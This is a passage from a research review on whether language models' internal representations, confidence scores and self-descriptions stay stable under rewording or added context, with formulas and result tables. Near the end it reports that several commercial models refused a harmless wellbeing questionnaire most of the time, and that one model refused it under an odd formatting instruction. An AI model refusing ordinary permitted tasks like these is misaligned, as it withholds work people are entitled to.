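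One possible cause is a change in the models. Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment and says the model versions in the paraphrase test may have had different training settings from those in the main experiment. Zolfaghari gives no separate score for these versions on the original wording, so it's impossible to tell how much of the fall came from the paraphrases.

### Shared words against shared meaning

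In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whether sentences with the same meaning have more similar activations than sentences with nearly the same words. Each test uses three sentences. In one example, the first is about a motorcycle parked inside a building, the second is a paraphrase that starts with the building, and the third repeats the first but replaces "inside" with "outside".

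A layer passes if the first two sentences are closer to each other than either is to the third. Closeness depends only on the angle between two activations, as with cosine similarity. If the distances were random, a layer would pass about a third of the time.

Rizwan and colleagues ran the test at every layer of several Llama and Gemma models and two embedding models. They used 5,000 prompts about facts, each with several paraphrases and misleading near-copies, and 4,752 sets of image captions. Shared words caused errors at every depth. When the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens, errors were most common roughly 40% to 60% of the way through the network and less common in later layers. Instruction-trained models did better than their base versions only in the second half of the layers.

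The embedding models were nearly perfect on the factual prompts, where the near-copy names a different person or thing. They did poorly on captions where only an attribute or a relation changed, as in the "inside" and "outside" example above. This supports the earlier concern that an embedding might fail to separate a drug that raises blood pressure from one that lowers it.

The middle layers' errors on the three-sentence test may come from a weak signal of meaning more than a strong signal of wording. Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes to recover each token from its activation, and found this easiest in the first layers and hardest around the middle. Scores on several standard tests of meaning also dipped around the middle, so both words and meaning seem hard to recover from those layers.

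These errors may also matter little for the model's final output. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, studied 14 models on multiple-choice prompts. In the middle layers, the activations across a prompt varied along only a few directions, then spread out again in later layers. This pattern persisted when Eliasof rewrote the prompts. The layers that were useful for telling good answers from bad ones came well after the narrow stage.

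Wording does matter in model editing, which changes a fact that a model states by adjusting its weights directly. Rizwan and colleagues made 2,000 edits in a row to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit, a method designed to leave other facts unchanged. They then prompted the model for unrelated facts, using wording that was either similar to an edit's or very different. For example, after an edit about where one person came from, a similarly worded prompt might ask where someone else came from.

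The model's most likely next token changed for 56.6% of the similarly worded prompts and 49.3% of the differently worded ones. A token that the edits had inserted for the same kind of fact was among the 100 most likely for 14.2% of the similarly worded prompts and 7.2% of the others. Shared wording made the spillover worse, but the top prediction also changed for nearly half of the differently worded prompts, so most of the damage must have had another cause, perhaps the number of edits.

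A layer that fails the three-sentence test may still represent the meaning. The distance is computed from every number in the activations, including those that track the wording, and these could outweigh a clear but smaller signal of meaning.

### Directions that respond to meaning

In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) looked for a signal that follows meaning rather than wording. For each of 1,400 short texts, they had a model write roughly 24 paraphrases and 21 versions with a changed meaning. Then, at one layer of each model they studied, they trained 256 directions to reproduce the shift in activations that a change of meaning causes, while responding as little as possible to paraphrases. Each reconstruction could use at most 32 of the directions.

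Their main measure compares the two kinds of shift on rewrites that they had not used to fit the directions. If $A$ contains the directions, $\Delta_m$ is the shift caused by a change of meaning and $\Delta_p$ the shift caused by a paraphrase of the same text, then the selectivity is

$$\text{selectivity} = \operatorname{mean}_m \frac{\lVert A^\top \Delta_m \rVert^2}{\operatorname{mean}_p \lVert A^\top \Delta_p \rVert^2}$$

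A value above 1 means that the directions respond more to meaning than to wording. In the seven models tested, these directions scored between 1.05 and 2.05. Random directions scored between 0.57 and 0.86, and the directions along which the activations shifted most scored between 0.58 and 0.93. Paraphrases therefore moved the activations as a whole more than changes of meaning did. This fits the results of Rizwan and colleagues, but it is partly due to the size of the edits, since many paraphrases recast a whole sentence while a change of meaning could be a single word.

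A smaller test with 210 rewrites of 21 texts is fairer, because it pairs changes of meaning that alter only a word or short phrase with closely matched paraphrases. For example, one change turns a request about the hunting behaviour of cats into one about their sleeping behaviour. The learned directions had a selectivity of 1.60 to 1.87 on the two models tested, but this time random directions also scored above 1, at 1.32 and 1.54. When the edits are similar in size, activations in general seem to respond more to meaning than to wording, and the learned directions seem to do so more strongly.

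Selectivity depends heavily on what changes. In the matched test, it was 2.26 to 4.02 when the action or relation changed, but only 0.65 to 1.15 when one entity was swapped for another. The main experiment shows a similar pattern. The table gives the range over four models.

| What changes | Selectivity |
|---|---|
| Entity | 0.49–0.58 |
| Attribute | 0.60–0.83 |
| Relation | 0.81–1.35 |
| Intent | 0.84–1.57 |
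| Quantity | 0.91–1.76 |
| Time | 1.46–2.32 |
| Negation | 1.69–4.82 |

DeepSeek averaged 1.05 but scored above 1 only on negation and time, so an average above 1 can hide many failures. The weakness with entities matters because the answers to many factual questions depend on which entity is named. For example, a question about the capital of France differs from one about the capital of Spain by only one name.

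Ahtesham and Zhong also tested whether the directions affect what a model outputs. They took a prompt with a changed meaning and removed the part of the resulting shift in the model's internal representation that the directions captured. In the median case, this closed between 7% and 29% of the gap to the original prompt's next-token probabilities, while removing shifts of the same size along other learned directions did almost nothing. The model evidently uses some of what these directions capture. This doesn't establish that the directions are special, because the experiment didn't compare them with other directions that reproduce the difference between two prompts equally well, which might have the same effect.

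### Is the model or the probe at fault?

If a probe trained on ordinary text fails on reworded text, the model may still represent the same information, but along a different direction. Training a new probe on the reworded text can show whether the information is still there. Zolfaghari only applied an existing direction to paraphrases, whereas Haller and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the altered text.

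Haller and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. When they trained their own probes on negated statements, with the true and false labels swapped, the AUROC was as high as before. The model's activations still separated true from false, so the earlier failures came from the probes.

Typos more plausibly cause a failure in the model. The retrained probes did worse on text with typos, and so did P(True), which doesn't read activations. Typos also lowered every model's benchmark scores in the study by Romanou and colleagues. But a misspelt name can be hard for a person to identify too, so some of the loss may come from information missing from the text. The effect of translation is harder to explain, because it lowered the probes' AUROC without noticeably raising perplexity. The models may represent truth less clearly in French and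 Spanish, or the translation program may have introduced errors.

Even a retrained probe can miss information that the model has. For Llama 3.1 70B, the network probe's slope was four times as steep as that of P(True) on True-False and nearly six times as steep on MMLU. Both methods used the same statements and perplexities, so this comparison avoids the difficulty with comparing models. The choice of layers may explain the difference. Haller and colleagues tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the eighth-from-last and last layers. In an 80-layer model, this skips more than 40 consecutive layers, including much of the later part where Rizwan and colleagues found meaning easier to separate from wording.

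People usually train a probe once and then apply it to whatever users type. A probe that doesn't carry over to new wording is therefore unreliable, even if the model still has the information. Training on several phrasings of each statement is an obvious remedy, but a probe that learns to ignore synonyms may also ignore some changes of name, because replacing one name with another looks much like replacing a word with its synonym.

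## Does a model's confidence ignore rewording and respond to a change of answer?

A model's stated confidence usually changes very little when someone rewords the instruction to answer a question, as a good confidence score should. But it also differs very little between answers that mean different things, so it is stable partly because it varies little in general. Rewording the request for the score changes the score more than rewording the request for the answer does.

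### Where a confidence score comes from

Researchers obtain confidence scores in four main ways, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* tests examples of each. One way uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens, as the length-normalised sequence likelihood does. Platt scaling adjusts that score with two numbers that researchers fit to answers already marked right or wrong.

Haller and colleagues scored statements with P(True), which comes from a second pass in which the model judges whether the proposed answer is true. Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes when asked how confident it is.

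The fourth way is to train a probe to predict whether the model is right. One such probe, SAPLMA, reads the activations at the last token of the answer. Another, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", reads them at the last token of the question, before the model has begun to answer.

Unlike the other scores, P(IK) therefore can't depend on the answer. For models that reason before they answer, *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before the reasoning, which estimates whether the model will solve the problem, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates whether the particular answer is right.

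### Three measures

*Calibration Is Not Enough* defines robustness, stability and sensitivity so that nobody needs to know which answers are correct. For robustness, the researchers ask each of $N$ questions under several wordings of the instruction. They keep the set $I_i$ of wordings under which the answer to question $i$ means the same as it did under the default wording, and compare the confidence scores $c_{i,m}$ across that set:

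$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{Std}_{m \in I_i}(c_{i,m})$$

For the other two measures, they keep the prompt fixed, sample several answers and group them by meaning. If $G_i$ is the largest group for question $i$ and $g_i$ the smallest, then

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{Std}_{y \in G_i}(c(y)) \qquad\qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\Delta(G_i, g_i) - \Delta(G_i, G_i)\big|$$

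Here $\Delta$ is the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from one group and an answer from the other. Subtracting $\Delta(G_i, G_i)$ accounts for the variation in confidence among answers that mean the same thing.

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia under five wordings of the instruction. It answers "Canberra" four times, with confidence 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and "Sydney" once, with confidence 0.3. The measure excludes the "Sydney" answer. The other four scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, so the robustness is 0.95.

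Suppose five samples from a single prompt produce three phrasings of Canberra, with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two phrasings of Sydney, with confidence 0.5 and 0.3. The standard deviation of the Canberra scores is 0.08, so the stability is 0.92. The six pairs that combine a Canberra answer with a Sydney answer differ in confidence by 0.40 on average. The nine pairs within the Canberra group, which include each answer paired with itself, differ by 0.09 on average. The sensitivity is the difference between these averages, 0.31. If the model had given all five answers a confidence of 0.8, the stability would be 1 and the sensitivity would be zero.

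Robustness and stability can't fall below 0.5, because the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5. A score of 0.9 is therefore less impressive than it looks. For example, Qwen2.5 14B gave the same correct answer, the anode, to a chemistry question under ten wordings of the instruction. P(True) was 1.00 for five wordings and 0.00 for the other five, so the robustness of P(True) on that question was the minimum of 0.5. The model's verbalized confidence was 0.95 every time.

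Sensitivity uses absolute differences in confidence, so a confidence score can be sensitive even when it is higher for the wrong answer. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B which kind of lens is thicker at the edges, some samples gave the right answer, "Concave", and others gave "Convex". The model's verbalized confidence was 0.00 for the right answer and 1.00 for the wrong one, giving a perfect sensitivity of 1.

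### An estimator that never looks at the answer

A simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* shows why the usual measures can miss a lack of sensitivity. The simulation has 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Each question has a difficulty $d$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each answer is right with probability $1-d$. One estimator uses only the difficulty and gives every answer to a question the same confidence, $1-d$.

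The table compares this estimator with an oracle given the correctness of each answer, an estimator that outputs 1 or 0 at random with odds set by the difficulty, and one that always outputs 0.5. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of answers.

| Estimator | ECE | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
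|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question difficulty only | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random 1 or 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The difficulty-only estimator has almost no calibration error because, among questions where it says 70%, about 70% of the answers are right. Its AUROC is high because right answers come mostly from easy questions. Writing $p$ for $1-d$, the right answers have a density of $2p$ and the wrong ones a density of $2(1-p)$, so the AUROC is

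$$\int_0^1 2p \left(\int_0^p 2(1-q)\,dq\right) dp = \int_0^1 2p\,(2p - p^2)\,dp = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

All of that comes from differences between questions. The estimator gives the same score to a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

The random estimator has a sensitivity of 0.18 from noise alone, so a sensitivity score is hard to interpret without the stability score. In about 18% of the simulated questions, all ten answers are right or all ten are wrong, so there is only one group. The simulation must leave these questions out, because counting them as zero would have lowered the oracle's perfect sensitivity to 0.82. If the main experiment also leaves them out, easy questions with unanimous answers don't lower its sensitivity scores.

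### Results on real models

The researchers tested ten estimators on 11 models from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen, OLMo and GPT families, with known sizes from 7 to 123 billion parameters. Only five of the estimators could be used on GPT-4o, the only commercial model. They took 1,000 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and PopQA.

To measure robustness, they wrote ten instructions, such as "Answer the question with minimal words" and "Provide an answer for the question without explanation", and had the models always choose the most likely token. For stability and sensitivity, they sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.7. The table gives average results on SciQ, a set of science questions, for seven of the estimators. Calib1 is a separate classifier that reads the text of the question and answer.

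| Estimator | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Platt scaling | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| P(IK) | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Calib1 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Results were similar on the other three question sets, where verbalized confidence had a sensitivity between 0.05 and 0.08 and P(True) between 0.20 and 0.28. GPT-4o's verbalized confidence was more sensitive than average, at 0.109 across the four sets, but its P(True) was more sensitive still, at 0.226. Larger models did slightly better on the three measures, though the trend varied a lot between estimators.

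P(IK) has a sensitivity of exactly zero because it produces its confidence score before the model answers. All ten sampled answers therefore get the same score, which makes both terms in the sensitivity formula zero. The probe is a real counterpart of the difficulty-only estimator and, like it, can look good on other measures. Its AUROC reached 0.82 on PopQA, and it had the best average ranking across all six measures in the study. It may also be the right tool for deciding whether to send a question to a larger model, since that decision doesn't require an answer.

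A weakness of both measures is that they depend on how spread out the scores are, as the rows for sequence likelihood and Platt scaling show. Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but it moves them closer together. That alone raised robustness from 0.94 to 0.99 and cut sensitivity from 0.17 to 0.04. Similarly, if the five scores in the Canberra example were each a tenth as far from 0.8, they would be 0.81, 0.80, 0.79, 0.77 and 0.75. The order would be the same, but stability would be 0.99 and sensitivity 0.03, which are almost the figures for verbalized confidence on SciQ.

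A score may therefore have low sensitivity because it varies over a narrow range, not because it fails to respond to a change of answer. Across models and estimators, stability and sensitivity were strongly negatively correlated (Kendall's τ = −0.80), as one would expect if the spread of the scores drives both. One way to allow for the spread is to divide sensitivity by the variation within a group (one minus the stability). On TriviaQA, that gives about 8 for verbalized confidence and 7 for P(True), although rounding makes the first figure very rough. By this measure, verbalized confidence doesn't look much less responsive than P(True).

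A more serious problem is that the models' verbalized confidence differed about as much between two groups of answers when both were right or both were wrong as when only one was right. Its sensitivity was 0.084 in the first kind of case and 0.089 in the second. The sensitivity of P(True) rose from 0.231 to 0.347, and SAPLMA's rose from 0.170 to 0.270.

### What the robustness scores leave out

The robustness results apply only to changes in the wording of instructions. The researchers kept the questions fixed to avoid introducing ambiguity, so their scores don't measure robustness to paraphrased questions. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, paraphrasing the questions changed many of the verdicts.

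They also excluded any wording that changed the answer. On average, 86% of the wordings remained for SciQ and 88% for TriviaQA, but only 70% for Natural Questions and 64% for PopQA. Answers that stay the same under rewording may well be the ones the model is surest of, and confidence in less certain answers could be less robust. But the exclusion avoids a common problem. As *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out, studies that change the prompt usually also change the answer being scored, which makes it hard to know why the confidence changed.

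An average can hide large changes on a few questions. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave the same answer to one trivia question under all ten instructions, but its verbalized confidence was 1.00 for half of them and 0.00 for the other half. There was some reason for doubt, because the question gives titanium's atomic weight as 22, which is its atomic number. Verbalized confidence had an average robustness of 0.985 on TriviaQA, so such complete reversals can't have occurred on more than about 3% of questions across the models.

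Stability is easier to achieve than its definition suggests. The paper's worked examples make sense only if repeated copies of an answer count separately. Most estimators give identical strings identical scores, so a model that repeats the same words nine times will look stable even if its confidence would change under a paraphrase.

The study leaves out methods that base confidence on agreement among samples, because the new measures already need several samples. Such methods wouldn't necessarily be more sensitive to a change of answer. Semantic entropy gives one number for all the answers to a question, and a score based on each answer's share of the samples would give two different answers the same confidence if each appeared five times.

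GPT-4o judged which answers meant the same thing, and its mistakes are another possible source of error. Two people checked 200 of its groupings, and one approved 97.5% of them and the other 96.5%, while GPT-5.5 approved 90.5%. These figures may somewhat overstate GPT-4o's accuracy, because approving a grouping is easier than sorting the answers independently. The answers were also short and factual, and longer ones would probably be harder to sort.

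### Rewording the request for confidence

Verbalized confidence needs two requests, one for the answer and one for the score. The main experiment reworded only the request for the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model's input for the score is nearly the same too, so high robustness is hardly surprising.

In an appendix, the researchers varied the second request instead. Average robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913, which means the average standard deviation of the scores rose about sixfold, from 0.014 to 0.087.

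Their seven versions of the request weren't all paraphrases, though. In three, the model gives the probability that its answer is correct, on a scale of 0 to 1, 0 to 100% or 0 to 10. Two others replace "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". The "certainty" version is printed with a scale of 0 to 10, although the paper describes the scale as 0 to 1. In the last two, the model chooses among 13 phrases, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", presented as a plain list or as lettered options.

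The researchers converted the phrases into numbers using a survey of how people interpret them. "Almost Certain" became 0.95 and "Very Good Chance" became 0.8. A model that wrote 100% five times and chose "Very Good Chance" twice would have a robustness of 0.91, about the average in the experiment. Some of the variation may therefore come from converting phrases into numbers. In support of this, scores correlated better between versions when only the scale or the key word changed than when the model had to choose a phrase. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble with the lettered options.

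*Look It Up* (2025) made a cleaner comparison of two wordings, "rate your confidence in the answer between 0 and 1" and "accompany your answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1", using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 queries. The two sets of scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88, with and without web search. These correlations are fairly high, but they would be the same if the second wording had lowered every score by 0.1.

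Some of the remaining disagreement may have nothing to do with wording. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) repeated the same confidence request for the same question. Claude's scores had an average standard deviation of 0.021 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.127 on GPQA. The second figure is larger than the variation across the seven versions in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. The models and sampling settings differ, so this doesn't show that wording had no effect there. It does mean that confidence scores, like answers, need a repeated prompt as a baseline.

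The effect of wording also seems to depend on the task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested two prompts for having a model verify its own answer, and found that the choice of prompt mattered in some settings, especially on TruthfulQA. With only two prompts, it's hard to say how large the effect usually is.

### The same components under different wordings

Another approach is to check whether a model uses the same internal parts to produce its confidence when someone rewords the request. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of two 3-billion-parameter models that raise stated confidence. The model answers a question and then rates its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replace a wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one and leave everything else unchanged.

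They measure the effect with the difference between the raw scores $u$ for a set of high numbers and a set of low ones:

$$L = \operatorname{mean}\,u(70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99) - \operatorname{mean}\,u(0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30)$$

A fall in $L$ means the model now leans less towards high confidence. The network's components are then ranked by their estimated contribution to the change. Most of the important ones are in the middle and later layers. On PopQA, weakening the top ten in Qwen2.5 3B reduced its expected calibration error from 0.492 to as little as 0.111.

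To see whether the ranking depended on the prompt, Zhao and colleagues repeated the search with three other wordings of the confidence question, using Qwen2.5 3B and PopQA. The table shows how many of the top components matched those found with the original wording.

| Confidence question | Change in $L$ | Top 5 shared | Top 10 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | −7.07 | 5 | 10 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | −10.63 | 4 | 8 |
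| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | −3.75 | 3 | 7 |
| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | −3.35 | 4 | 6 |

The overlap is much larger than chance would produce. The model has 36 feed-forward blocks, which make up nearly all the top components, and two random sets of ten blocks would share fewer than three on average. The model therefore seems to use many of the same parts however someone phrases the request, at least for one small model on one set of questions.

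The size of the effect was less consistent. Replacing the answer changed $L$ about three times as much under the second wording as under the fourth. The measure may distort the result for the third wording because it uses only the first token of each number. Qwen models split numbers into digits, so a confidence of 100 starts with the same token as 10 or 15 and counts as low.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the replacement answer. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model wrongly answered "architect". They replaced this with the correct answer, "politician", then with its synonym "political leader", the plausible but wrong "priest", and the unrelated "board game". Over many such questions, the average change in $L$ was −8.50 for correct answers, −8.24 for their synonyms, −7.71 for plausible wrong answers and −8.68 for unrelated ones. The researchers conclude that the components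 respond to the answer the model has committed to, mostly regardless of whether it is true.

This seems right for the cases studied, but the experiment used questions selected because inserting the correct answer sharply lowered confidence. On other questions, inserting it had little effect or raised confidence, and a separate search on the questions where confidence rose found a different set of components. The experiment therefore doesn't show that stated confidence is never sensitive to correctness. One simple explanation is that the model stated lower confidence in any answer it wouldn't have given itself.

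Other work supports that explanation. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* reports that a chat model tends to be more confident in its own answer than in the same answer supplied by the user. The two prompts in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) differ only slightly in wording. One asks how confident the model is that "your answer" is correct, and the other asks about "the answer", which appears in the user's message. The prompts also differ in who gave the answer, so they aren't paraphrases, but who gave the answer shouldn't affect how likely it is to be right.

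The model takes its answer into account in some way when it states its confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used activations to predict the confidence a model would later state. Activations just before the answer explained about 20% of the variation, and those just after it explained about 75%. Intervening on the activations before the answer didn't change the stated confidence. So stated confidence differs from P(IK), which can't use the answer. If the model evaluates its answer but nearly always writes 90 or 95, most of the information from that evaluation is lost.

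### Cues about how confident to be

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* compares the confidence a model states with the probability it gives to the option it chose. Across 30 models and eight classification tasks, the average correlation on individual questions was only 0.135. The researchers also tested several changes to the prompt, most of which did more than reword it.

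The sample scores in the prompt clearly affected the scores the models gave, though they were meant only to show the format. When two worked examples had the same confidence score, the models' own scores bunched together, and when an example had a very high score, the models mostly answered between 8 and 10. In both cases, the models' scores varied less, which left less room for them to track the probabilities. The best results came from sample scores that were close but not equal, such as 5 and 6.

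In another test, the researchers put a short remark before the task and measured the effect on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Confidence is on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Added text | Mean stated confidence | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism, such as a remark that the last answer was full of mistakes | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Praise, such as "Your last answer was perfect" | 8.81 | 0.130 |
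| Irrelevant text, such as a remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Request to report the model's own final-layer probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

The paper concludes that the tone of a prompt can inflate confidence, but the increases are small and the irrelevant remarks account for much of them. Praise raised confidence by 0.38 points, irrelevant text by 0.23, and criticism by 0.18. The researchers compared each kind of remark with the original prompt rather than with the irrelevant text, so it isn't clear that tone mattered much beyond the effect of adding a sentence.

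The last row of the table directly instructs the model how to produce the score, and this instruction had no significant effect on either figure. A model may be unable to read its own output probabilities and write them down, even if it can parse the request. However, asking for confidence can slightly change the probabilities. In base models, which haven't had instruction training, the average probability of the chosen option fell from 0.617 without a confidence request to 0.569 or 0.596 with one, depending on the prompt. Accuracy didn't change, and instruction-trained models showed no significant difference.

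An ideal system would not respond to all these changes in the same way. "How sure are you?" and "How certain are you?" mean the same thing, so the score should stay the same. A remark about a toaster adds no relevant information, so it shouldn't change the score either. Praise such as "You are very reliable at solving this task" is a claim about how often the model is right, and a system that believed it could reasonably become more confident. By the same reasoning, criticism of earlier answers should lower confidence if it has any effect, but in this experiment it raised confidence. A lower score after an instruction such as "never claim more than 70%" would show that the model had followed the instruction, but it wouldn't be evidence about robustness.

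An instruction can also change what a model does with its confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told models to answer a multiple-choice question only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, and otherwise to choose a fifth option to ask for help. Raising the threshold changes the meaning of the prompt, so the model should ask for help more often even if its confidence stays the same. At a threshold of 100%, it should nearly always ask.

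The wording that worked for GPT-4o failed with Gemma 3 27B, which asked for help less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34.4% of the time above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction. With 13 of them, Gemma asked for help more than 80% of the time at the 100% threshold. For their main experiment, they used the best paraphrase, with which Gemma asked for help 100% of the time at that threshold. A model can therefore appear to ignore its confidence under one wording and act on it under another, so testing only the first prompt would probably have led to the wrong conclusion.

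## Do models describe themselves the same way when the question is changed?

A model's description of itself often changes when someone adds an unrelated task or instruction to the question. Rewording the question seems to matter less for scores averaged over many items, though it can change individual results a lot. Some apparent rewordings change the question's meaning, so a different answer may be correct.

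### A wellbeing questionnaire with added instructions

Tagliabue and Dung gave four models the Ryff scale, a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's wellbeing. It has 42 statements, seven on each of six topics: autonomy, mastery of one's environment, personal growth, relations with others, purpose in life and self-acceptance. A respondent rates each statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The scoring program reverses half the ratings, because agreement indicates higher wellbeing for some statements and lower wellbeing for others. It then adds up the ratings to give a total from 42 to 294, with higher totals meaning greater reported wellbeing.

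The researchers rewrote the statements that assume a human life. For example, one about conversations with family and friends became one about valuing thoughtful exchanges with others. They told the models to answer as themselves and not as a simulated persona, and sent each statement in a separate call so that a model couldn't see its other ratings. The four models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7, and Hermes 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the commercial models the researchers initially tried refused the task 80% to 100% of the time.

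Each model completed the questionnaire 20 times at a temperature of 0.7 with the plain prompt, and 20 times in each of five other conditions. Three of these each added a formatting instruction: put the whole reply in a code block, end every sentence with a random mathematical symbol, or put a flower emoji after every word. In the fourth, the prompt began with a dialogue between two people who feel that they are only pretending to cope, and the model also had to rate how suitable the dialogue was for a national newspaper. In the fifth, the model had to assume, for that conversation, that it disliked cats. The table gives the average totals. An asterisk marks a score that did not differ significantly from the plain-prompt score.

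| Added text | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 | Hermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 177.7 | 170.3 | 210.0 | 160.7 |
| Code block | 204.0 | 190.6 | 212.6* | 165.2* |
| Mathematical symbols | 194.1 | 172.2* | 194.4 | 173.4 |
| Flower emojis | 199.1 | 175.0 | no valid data | 182.9 |
| Dialogue | 198.7 | 202.2 | 253.1 | 167.3 |
| Dislike of cats | 195.5 | 198.0 | 235.7 | 154.7 |

Sixteen of the 19 comparisons were significant, and the score rose in 14 of those. Two of the smaller changes, for Hermes with the dialogue and with the cats, would not be significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Sonnet 3.7 changed the most. Its average rating per statement, after reversal, rose from 5.0 to 6.0 when the dialogue came first. With the flower emojis, it mostly refused to answer, although it had rated the same statements in every other condition.

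The paper reports effect sizes as large as 5.9 standard deviations, but these are not comparable with effect sizes in human psychology. The standard deviation here measures how much one model's total varies between repeated runs, not how much people differ. It is small because noise in the 42 ratings largely cancels out in the total. Opus 4's total rose by 26 points with the code block, an effect size of 5.7, but the rise averages about 0.6 points per statement on a seven-point scale.

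Results may still have changed in the three groups marked with asterisks, although the paper treats those groups as practically equivalent. Hermes's 4.5-point rise with the code block doesn't count as significant, but its 6.0-point fall with the cats does.

The dialogue condition might seem open to a scoring error, since it asks for two numbers and a program could pick up the newspaper rating by mistake. That can't explain the higher scores. If a model gives the same rating $k$ to every statement, reversing half of them makes the total

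$$21k + 21(8 - k) = 168$$

whatever $k$ is. Ratings unrelated to the statements also average 168, so stray newspaper ratings would have pulled Sonnet 3.7's total down towards 168, not up to 253.

Tagliabue and Dung also conclude that models report lower wellbeing at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero. All four models scored higher at zero, Hermes by 18 points and the Claude models by 4 to 5. But each model was run only once at zero, and the significance test treats that run's score as exact, even though a commercial model may give different answers to the same input at that temperature.

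A real difference in ratings between temperatures also wouldn't mean that a model's view of itself had changed. If a model gives the rating 6 a probability of 0.6 and the rating 4 a probability of 0.4, it always answers 6 at temperature zero, but its answers average 5.2 when the program samples with those probabilities.

### Consistent answers at different levels

Within each condition, a model's ratings on the same topic were mostly consistent. The researchers passed a completed questionnaire if the seven ratings had a standard deviation below 2 on at least four of the six topics. Nearly all passed. The main exception was Hermes with the flower emojis, where a third failed. Ratings picked at random from 1 to 7 have a standard deviation of about 2, so a questionnaire answered at random would sometimes pass, but 20 in a row almost never would.

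Tagliabue and Dung find this notable because each rating came from a fresh call with no memory of the others. They suggest a model may need some stable internal reference point to answer so consistently. Because score levels changed between conditions, they propose some models have several internally consistent ways of describing themselves. They compare the change to nudging a radio dial slightly and landing on a completely different station.

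However, the same network produces every rating, so ratings can agree across calls without any memory. A model that has learned to describe itself as curious, friendly and fairly independent would give compatible ratings in every call. Noncommittal answers can also pass the rule, since a model that chose 4, "neither agree nor disagree", for every statement would have a standard deviation of zero.

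The totals provide some evidence about which of these happened. With the plain prompt, Hermes, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 all scored within 10 points of 168, so many of their ratings may have been neutral. Sonnet 3.7 scored 253. A model can only score that high by agreeing with most of the favourable statements and disagreeing with most of the unfavourable ones, so its ratings must have followed what the statements meant.

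Neutral answers could also explain why Opus 4's score rose in every condition. Its five scores with added text are within 10 points of one another, and only the plain-prompt score stands apart. All five comparisons use that score as their baseline, so one low baseline is enough to produce five increases. The researchers had selected models that tend to express uncertainty about their inner states rather than deny them, and they warn that this could pull ratings towards the middle. If any extra task makes Opus 4 hedge less often, its score would rise whatever the task. Confirming this would require the individual ratings, not just the totals. The totals also can't show whether the ratings reflect anything inside the model. *Don't Ask* (2026) investigates that question by comparing numeric self-ratings with probes of activations.

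### Context or wording?

All five conditions keep the questionnaire's statements and rating scale the same and add a task, a story or a trait to the prompt. Tagliabue and Dung describe the prompts as semantically equivalent, but "rate this statement" and "rate this statement and put a flower after every word" are different requests. Under the earlier definitions for prompts, the additions are perturbations but not paraphrases. The results therefore show that the models' self-reports depend on context, but provide little evidence about whether they depend on wording.

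Dependence on context is still a problem for treating the score as a measure of wellbeing. A request for a code block has no bearing on whether a respondent has a purpose in life, so it should not move a stable report by 26 points. Other additions are less clearly irrelevant, since the instruction about cats asks the model to play a slightly altered version of itself and the dialogue includes two unhappy people for comparison. Suggestive context can have a similar effect in other settings, as when *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes a tool to models as a source of relief.

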